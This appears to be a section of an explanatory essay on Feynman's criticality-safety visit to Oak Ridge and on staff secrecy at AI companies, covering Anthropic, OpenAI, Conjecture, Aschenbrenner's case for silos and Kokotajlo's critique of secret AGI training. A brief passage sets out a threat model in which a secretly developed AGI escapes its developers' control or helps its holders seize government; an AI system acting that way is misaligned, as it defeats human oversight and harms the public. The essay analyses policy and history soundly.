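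When a neutron splits a uranium-235 nucleus, the nucleus releases more than two new neutrons on average. These move fast, and most fast neutrons that meet a small amount of uranium leave without splitting anything. Water slows them down because they lose energy when they hit its hydrogen nuclei, and slow neutrons are far more likely to split uranium-235. Galison gives the rule that Feynman later wrote for the Oak Ridge engineers. Let U be the fraction of fast neutrons that slow down in the solution, and F the fraction of slow neutrons that go on to split a nucleus. A chain reaction can just sustain itself when

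2.15 × U × F = 1

where 2.15 is the average number of new neutrons. If 80 percent of the neutrons slow down, for example, the solution reaches this point when about 58 percent of the slow ones cause another fission. Adding cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, lowers F and makes the solution safer. A tank that crossed the line would not destroy a city, but its radiation could kill the people nearby.

Feynman said that Emilio Segrè, an Italian-born physicist who led a group at Los Alamos, discovered the problem almost by chance. The Oak Ridge chemists kept getting their measurements of uranium-235 wrong, and Segrè insisted on visiting them despite the Army's objections. He saw workers wheeling a large container of uranium solution and asked whether they would handle the purified material the same way. They saw no reason not to, and he asked whether it would explode.

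Oppenheimer had two groups at Los Alamos calculate safe quantities, and Feynman took the results to Oak Ridge in place of Christy, who had caught pneumonia. Feynman found the danger worse than Segrè had reported, because Segrè had noticed a large stack of boxes in one room but missed another on the far side of the same wall.

Before Feynman could address the plant's managers and engineers, a lieutenant told him that the colonel wanted him to give safety instructions without explaining how neutrons worked. Feynman answered that it was "impossible for them to obey a bunch of rules unless they understand" the reasons. He added that Los Alamos could not otherwise accept responsibility for the plant's safety, which Oppenheimer had told him to say if necessary. The colonel asked for five minutes to think, then agreed. Feynman explained the physics, and the engineers set up small groups to make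 their own calculations and started redesigning the plant.

### What other sources confirm

Segrè (1993), in *A Mind Always in Motion*, confirms the danger and blames the same cause, writing that the local chemists had not considered it "because of compartmentalization." His account of the discovery differs from Feynman's. Segrè said Oppenheimer sent him and a colleague, Richard Dodson, specifically to check whether enough uranium might collect somewhere to start a reaction. They found several dangerous spots and corrected them. Segrè was under orders not to reveal secret information, but thought it better to stretch the rules than to risk a nuclear disaster.

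Galison used Feynman's wartime papers to reconstruct the visit. Feynman inspected the plant, spent the night of 24 April 1944 writing his report and presented it the next day to a group that included Colonel K. D. Nichols and a Lieutenant Zumwalt, the officer in Feynman's story. Feynman told them they could store any quantity of ordinary uranium. For uranium enriched to 50 percent, the safe limit in water without cadmium was 350 grams, less than a fiftieth of the 20 kilograms he remembered the Army worrying about.

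The danger, the visit and the technical advice are therefore well supported by sources other than Feynman's talk, but Feynman is the only source for the argument with the colonel and the colonel's five minutes at the window.

Feynman's claim that people cannot obey rules they do not understand is too strong. He gave Oak Ridge rules himself, such as how far apart to keep boxes and where to put cadmium. Galison suggests that such rules are most useful to people who lack a specialist's background. Segrè and Dodson also made dangerous spots safe while under orders to keep the physics secret, though Segrè does not say how much they told the staff.

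A narrower version of the claim is more convincing. Some people at a plant need to understand the reasons for the rules, because no list of rules will cover every situation. A limit on the number of boxes in each room would have allowed the two stacks on either side of the wall. Feynman also warned that a flood could surround dry uranium with water and make a previously safe amount dangerous. An engineer who knew only the limits would have little reason to connect flooding with a nuclear accident. But understanding the physics didn't guarantee that someone would notice a danger, since Segrè understood it very well and still missed the second stack.

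The engineers used what they learned. Later that year, a Lieutenant Colonel Ruhoff took Feynman's preliminary figures for some new storage tanks, made his own estimates and suggested lining the tanks with cadmium. Feynman checked and told him the lining was unnecessary. The design was already safe if its surroundings reflected fewer than 80 percent of the neutrons escaping from a tank, and Feynman's deliberately high estimate was that the other tanks, floor and ceiling would reflect no more than 60 percent.

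The colonel's concession was limited. Feynman could explain how neutrons behaved in water and cadmium without describing the bomb's design, and Oppenheimer had given him the names of technically able people who had to attend. Groves's rule should have allowed them this information from the start, because their jobs required it. But the officers applying the rule did not know enough physics to recognize that need, and the chemists did not know enough to ask. The workers who moved the containers were not on Oppenheimer's list and presumably kept following instructions.

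## Secrecy among staff at AI labs, and how Los Alamos is cited

Companies that build advanced AI face a choice like the one Groves and Oppenheimer argued over. They want to keep competitors and foreign governments from getting their model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and their algorithmic secrets (unpublished methods that make training cheaper or better). A company can restrict access to its weights and still let its researchers talk freely. Algorithmic secrets are harder to protect because researchers need them for their work and can often explain one in a conversation.

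### What the companies restrict

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*, that his company shared each of its "compute multipliers" only with people who needed to know about it. These are training improvements that have the same effect as buying more computing power. Very few employees could therefore leak all of them, while more could leak one. Amodei called this the standard strategy of intelligence agencies and resistance cells, and he urged other AI companies to adopt it. He said that a company of 1,000 people in which everyone knew every secret would be guaranteed to have both a leaker and a spy.

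An example with invented numbers shows the rule's effect. Suppose a company has 200 researchers, five leaders and ten methods, or "multipliers", that each cut the cost of training by a factor of 1.2, for a combined factor of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6.2. Each person has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking everything they know. The company can tell everyone all ten methods, or it can tell only the leaders all ten and divide the researchers into ten groups of 20 that each learn one.

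| | Everyone knows all ten | Each group knows one |
|---|---|---|
| Saving a rival gets from one researcher's leak | 6.2 times cheaper | 1.2 times cheaper |
| People who could leak a particular method | 205 | 25 |
| Chance that a particular method leaks | 87% | 22% |
| Chance that all ten leak | 87% | 5% |
| Chance that something leaks | 87% | 87% |

The percentages come from 1 − 0.99ⁿ, the chance that at least one of n people leaks. Dividing the methods does not make a leak less likely, since 205 employees still know something they could leak, but it makes the typical leak much smaller. The benefit shrinks if researchers talk across groups or need several methods to do their jobs.

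Conjecture, a small company working on AI alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend), published its need-to-know policy. Its staff calculated that if each of 30 people has a 95 percent chance of keeping the company's secrets, the chance that all 30 keep them is 21 percent. Every secret project has a written list of the people who know about it, and one coordinator knows every secret. Conjecture asks employees to share secrets by word of mouth where possible, as Groves did. Anyone can ask to make a new project secret, and the coordinator agrees by default. Making the project public later requires the consent of everyone on it and a strong majority of trusted outsiders.

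OpenAI limits a project's details to employees cleared for that project, a practice it reportedly calls information tenting. The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, drawing on a 2025 Financial Times report, gives the example of o1, a model code-named Strawberry. People working on o1 could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access. OpenAI also introduced biometric access controls and kept internal systems offline unless someone explicitly approved a connection.

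These measures followed accusations that the Chinese company DeepSeek had built its R1 model partly by distillation, training it on another model's outputs. OpenAI said it was not responding to a specific incident. The tent around o1 almost certainly came before the dispute, since OpenAI has suggested that DeepSeek distilled R1 from o1, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025).

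Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked at OpenAI from May 2024 to June 2025, wrote about the company's secrecy. Gizmodo's *A Top Engineer Reveals OpenAI’s Culture of Secrets and Chaos* recounts that OpenAI ran on the messaging program Slack, with separate workspaces and layers of permissions. French-Owen regularly saw press stories about things OpenAI had not yet announced to its own staff. Windows Central's *Inside OpenAI’s Slack-driven evolution* adds that the company closely guarded its revenue and spending figures.

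But French-Owen also described small groups starting projects without asking permission, and teams quickly forming around the promising ones. People can't join a project they haven't heard of, so the tents probably covered only part of the work. He counted three or four prototypes of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, before the company decided to launch one. This looks like the duplication that critics of silos predict, but Gizmodo attributes it to the freedom OpenAI gave individuals.

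By Amodei's accounts in 2023 and 2026, Anthropic combined its restrictions on methods with unusual openness about strategy. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei says he spends up to 40% of his time*, reports that Amodei addresses the whole company, now about 2,500 people, every two weeks. He brings a three- or four-page document, talks for an hour about products, geopolitics and the AI industry, and answers questions. He says he can be "entirely unfiltered" with people he trusts.

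Amodei's openness in these talks is consistent with his earlier certainty that a company of 1,000 would contain a spy, if the talks leave out the details of training methods. A spy who learned Anthropic's view of geopolitics would still have to work out how to train the model. The talks also resemble the colloquium in their effect on morale, since Amodei wants them to make everyone "feel the mission." At the colloquium, however, scientists brought technical problems to one another, while at Anthropic's meetings the chief executive explains the company's direction to everyone.

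### The argument for silos

Harris and Harris (2025) say in *America's Superintelligence Project* that the idea of a Manhattan Project for AI reached the mainstream in June 2024, when Leopold Aschenbrenner published a long manifesto. Aschenbrenner had been a researcher at OpenAI, where he criticized the company's security in an internal memo. OpenAI had fired him, allegedly for leaking sensitive information.

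Aschenbrenner thought algorithmic secrets needed strong protection years before model weights did, because a stolen model soon becomes outdated, while a method can improve every later model. He estimated that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, while only dozens at any one company needed the implementation details of a given breakthrough. A company could vet those dozens, separate them from other staff and monitor them closely. He pointed to trading firms, which keep their advantage even though an employee could give much of it away in an hour's conversation.

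Harris and Harris, who interviewed more than 100 specialists, agree that conversation is the problem. They write that one expert can pass some algorithmic secrets to another in ten minutes, and that these could save the recipient billions of dollars. Because they can be told so quickly, such secrets are more like Groves's trade formula than like the knowledge needed to run his plants, though a recipient still needs the computers and engineers to use them.

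Aschenbrenner accepted that security would slow research. A company that slowed down by 10 percent might lose ground to its competitors, he argued, but the United States would do better to keep 90 percent of its pace than to have everything stolen. This compares two extremes. Suppose instead that rivals steal a share p of a company's progress when its staff talk freely, so the company keeps 1 − p as its lead. If silos slow the work by a share s and reduce the stolen share to q, the company comes out ahead when

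(1 − s)(1 − q) > 1 − p

If half of all progress leaks and silos slow the work by 10 percent, silos are worthwhile as long as they bring leakage below about 44 percent, which is a modest target. Morrison guessed that strict compartmentalization would have added six months to the 27 or so that Los Alamos took. At that 18 percent slowdown, leakage would have to fall below 39 percent. If silos cut the pace in half, they would have to stop every leak just to make up for the lost progress. Aschenbrenner's case is therefore strong if the slowdown is near 10 percent, but he offered that figure as an illustration and did not measure it.

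He also overstated how lax the companies were, writing in 2024 that they had basically no silos, although Amodei had described Anthropic's a year earlier. OpenAI has since reportedly moved in the direction he wanted. Researchers told Harris and Harris in 2025 that security had improved somewhat but could not withstand an attack by a foreign government. In *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, a former OpenAI researcher recalls security experts at major labs saying that China had probably already penetrated those labs.

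Aschenbrenner predicted that the labs would leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months, a period that ended in June 2026. The prediction is hard for outsiders to judge, because a government that stole a method would hide the theft, and a Chinese company that announced a similar method might have discovered it independently.

### The arguments against them

Supporters of tighter security concede that it hinders research. Harris and Harris say that vetting and monitoring "slow down research and frustrate researchers." Conjecture noted that people benefit a great deal from asking many others about their work, and that most ideas are valuable because they help someone else think. Under its policy, Conjecture deliberately gives up some of these benefits. Keeping track of every secret idea would be impractical, so it usually makes a whole project secret, even though this hides more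 than necessary.

Conjecture also worried that secrecy could isolate its employees. Many were young immigrants who socialized largely with their coworkers and mostly talked with them about work. Someone who feels isolated is more likely to tell a secret, so siloing projects can weaken security. Conjecture considered giving people some open work alongside their secret projects.

Besides slowing research, secrecy can protect a bad plan from criticism. *Lessons from the Cold War on Information Hazards*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, argues this from the history of American nuclear planning after 1945. Most of President Truman's senior officials did not know how many bombs the country had. Under Truman's successor, Dwight Eisenhower, the Air Force's Strategic Air Command planned to use nearly all its weapons in a first strike, while the country's arsenal grew to about 18,000. Analysts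 at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, found problems with the strategy of striking Soviet forces first, but the command could dismiss their findings because it had not shared its intelligence with them.

The post accepts that compartmentalization limits what a spy can reveal, but objects to how the government divided its secrets. The armed services and agencies each kept their own, so they duplicated one another's planning and nobody could criticize the plan as a whole. The post recommends dividing secrets by smaller objectives instead, and letting the people responsible for the overall plan see everything they need.

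Secrecy was only part of what went wrong. Rival services would have had reasons to protect their own plans even if they had shared more information. Eisenhower learned that the command's plans were excessive and still did not order a study of the lasting environmental effects. An AI company could have the same trouble. A safety researcher without access to the information would never see the problem, but one who does see it still needs someone with authority to act on it.

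Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher who described the labs' security staff, took up this problem in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He defines AGI as an AI system at least as good as the best people at every cognitive task. He expects that a company would keep such a system secret for months, even from most of its own employees, while using it to build better ones. Only a few dozen people would be checking whether it was trustworthy, and company leaders and a few officials would decide which of their warnings to take seriously. Those leaders and officials could lose control of the system if they judged wrongly. Even if they kept control, they would have a technology powerful enough to help them take over the government.

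Kokotajlo thinks telling the White House would not solve this, because a president who had agreed to the secrecy might treat a whistleblower as a traitor. This worry has some support, since the legislators Stimson briefed then helped keep their colleagues uninformed.

Kokotajlo would keep the weights secret but have companies publish their systems' test scores and their reasons for thinking the systems safe. He would also give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access, and let employees criticize the safety case in public without asking permission. He once thought such openness would make competitors race harder, but now thinks they will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that China will learn what is happening by spying.

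His reply is less convincing about other American companies, which probably can't spy as well as a government. A company working at full speed could still change course if it learned that a rival's approach had succeeded. Conjecture took this seriously enough to forbid employees from revealing even its interest in using certain published techniques to speed up training.

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner disagree less than it first appears. Aschenbrenner mainly wanted to restrict information about how a method works, and Kokotajlo mainly wants people to know what the resulting system can do and how it might fail. A company could limit that information to 40 employees and tell all its staff about the system's abilities and possible failures. The 40 might have to include safety researchers, who could need some details of the method because the way a company trains a system can affect how it fails.

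### Which history the writers use

Amodei told Patel that he was "a bit inspired" by Leo Szilard, who kept his early work on the chain reaction secret. Around 2017, Amodei wrote a document about how AI improves with more computing power and showed it to only a few people. Aschenbrenner admired Szilard for pressing Enrico Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite could be used in a reactor. German physicists had measured graphite wrongly and chose heavy water instead, a mistake that Aschenbrenner believed doomed their project.

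Both examples concern secrecy toward outsiders. Amodei justified Anthropic's internal silos by comparing them to intelligence work. He brought up Szilard later in the interview, but not as a model for silos. Szilard would be an awkward one, because he blamed Groves's compartmentalization for delaying the bomb by eighteen months.

Kokotajlo points out that the Manhattan Project's leaders kept their secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. He also mentions the physicists who calculated whether the first test might ignite the atmosphere, and expects an AGI project to face equally serious questions with "fewer calculations and more speculation."

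In a passage quoted by Willison (2025) in *Reflections on OpenAI*, French-Owen says that OpenAI "started like Los Alamos" because it was a group of scientists and tinkerers exploring the cutting edge. His comparison has little to do with secrecy. Harris and Harris use "Manhattan Project" more loosely, for a large government effort to build and protect advanced AI.

The AI Frontiers article describes Los Alamos in more detail but gets an important part wrong. It says that working groups were separated and that people could discuss their work only with their closest colleagues. That describes the production plants better than Los Alamos, where the scientists had accepted isolation partly in exchange for less compartmentalization. None of these writers bases a comparison on the colloquium or on Feynman's computing group, although both are more directly relevant to what a company should tell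 its staff.

### How an AI company differs from Los Alamos

AI companies would have trouble offering their researchers the same exchange. Their employees live in ordinary cities, go to parties with people from rival companies and can leave to work for those companies. Harris and Harris recommend moving sensitive research to remote sites, partly because spies with listening devices are harder to spot in a city. Dean Ball, a policy researcher quoted by AI Frontiers, expects that engineers told to live in rural North Dakota would join a startup instead. Harris and Harris think many of the best engineers would agree to move because they see the work as a calling. Los Alamos recruited people who felt that way, but during a world war and for a limited time.

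A company that cannot control what its employees do after work has more reason to limit what they know. It also has more reason to worry about former employees, since researchers who change jobs take its methods with them. Silos limit how many methods each researcher can take, but competitors most want to hire the people who understand the most.

Model weights pose a different risk from anything at Los Alamos. The Soviet Union received the design of the plutonium bomb but still needed years to produce the plutonium and build the bomb. Someone who copies a model's weights has the finished model and needs only the computers to run it. In 2023 Amodei admitted that a foreign government could steal Anthropic's weights if it made this its top priority.

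Protecting weights need not interfere much with discussion. Sella Nevo, lead author of a RAND report on the subject, told AI Frontiers that most work at the labs does not require direct read access to a leading model's full weights. A company could therefore keep the weights in a highly secure system that only a small group can enter, and let everyone else talk about their research. Groves could not do this with the bomb's design, because the physicists had to know it to work on the bomb.

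Through distillation, a rival can learn from a model without help from the developer's staff, by sending questions to a model that is on sale and training its own model on the answers. OpenAI restricted staff conversation about o1 but then sold access to the model. If OpenAI's suspicion about DeepSeek is right, DeepSeek learned from the product without needing to recruit anyone who was allowed to discuss it. Tighter internal secrecy would not prevent this. OpenAI would have to limit who can use the model, or detect customers who are collecting its answers for training.

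The employees also know more from the start than many Manhattan Project workers did. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic know that they are building AI and generally understand how it works, whereas Feynman's machine operators did not know what their numbers meant. Silos at these companies mainly keep researchers from learning other groups' results. Szilard complained about this kind of ignorance, which is hard to notice from inside because a researcher who has never heard of a result cannot ask for it.
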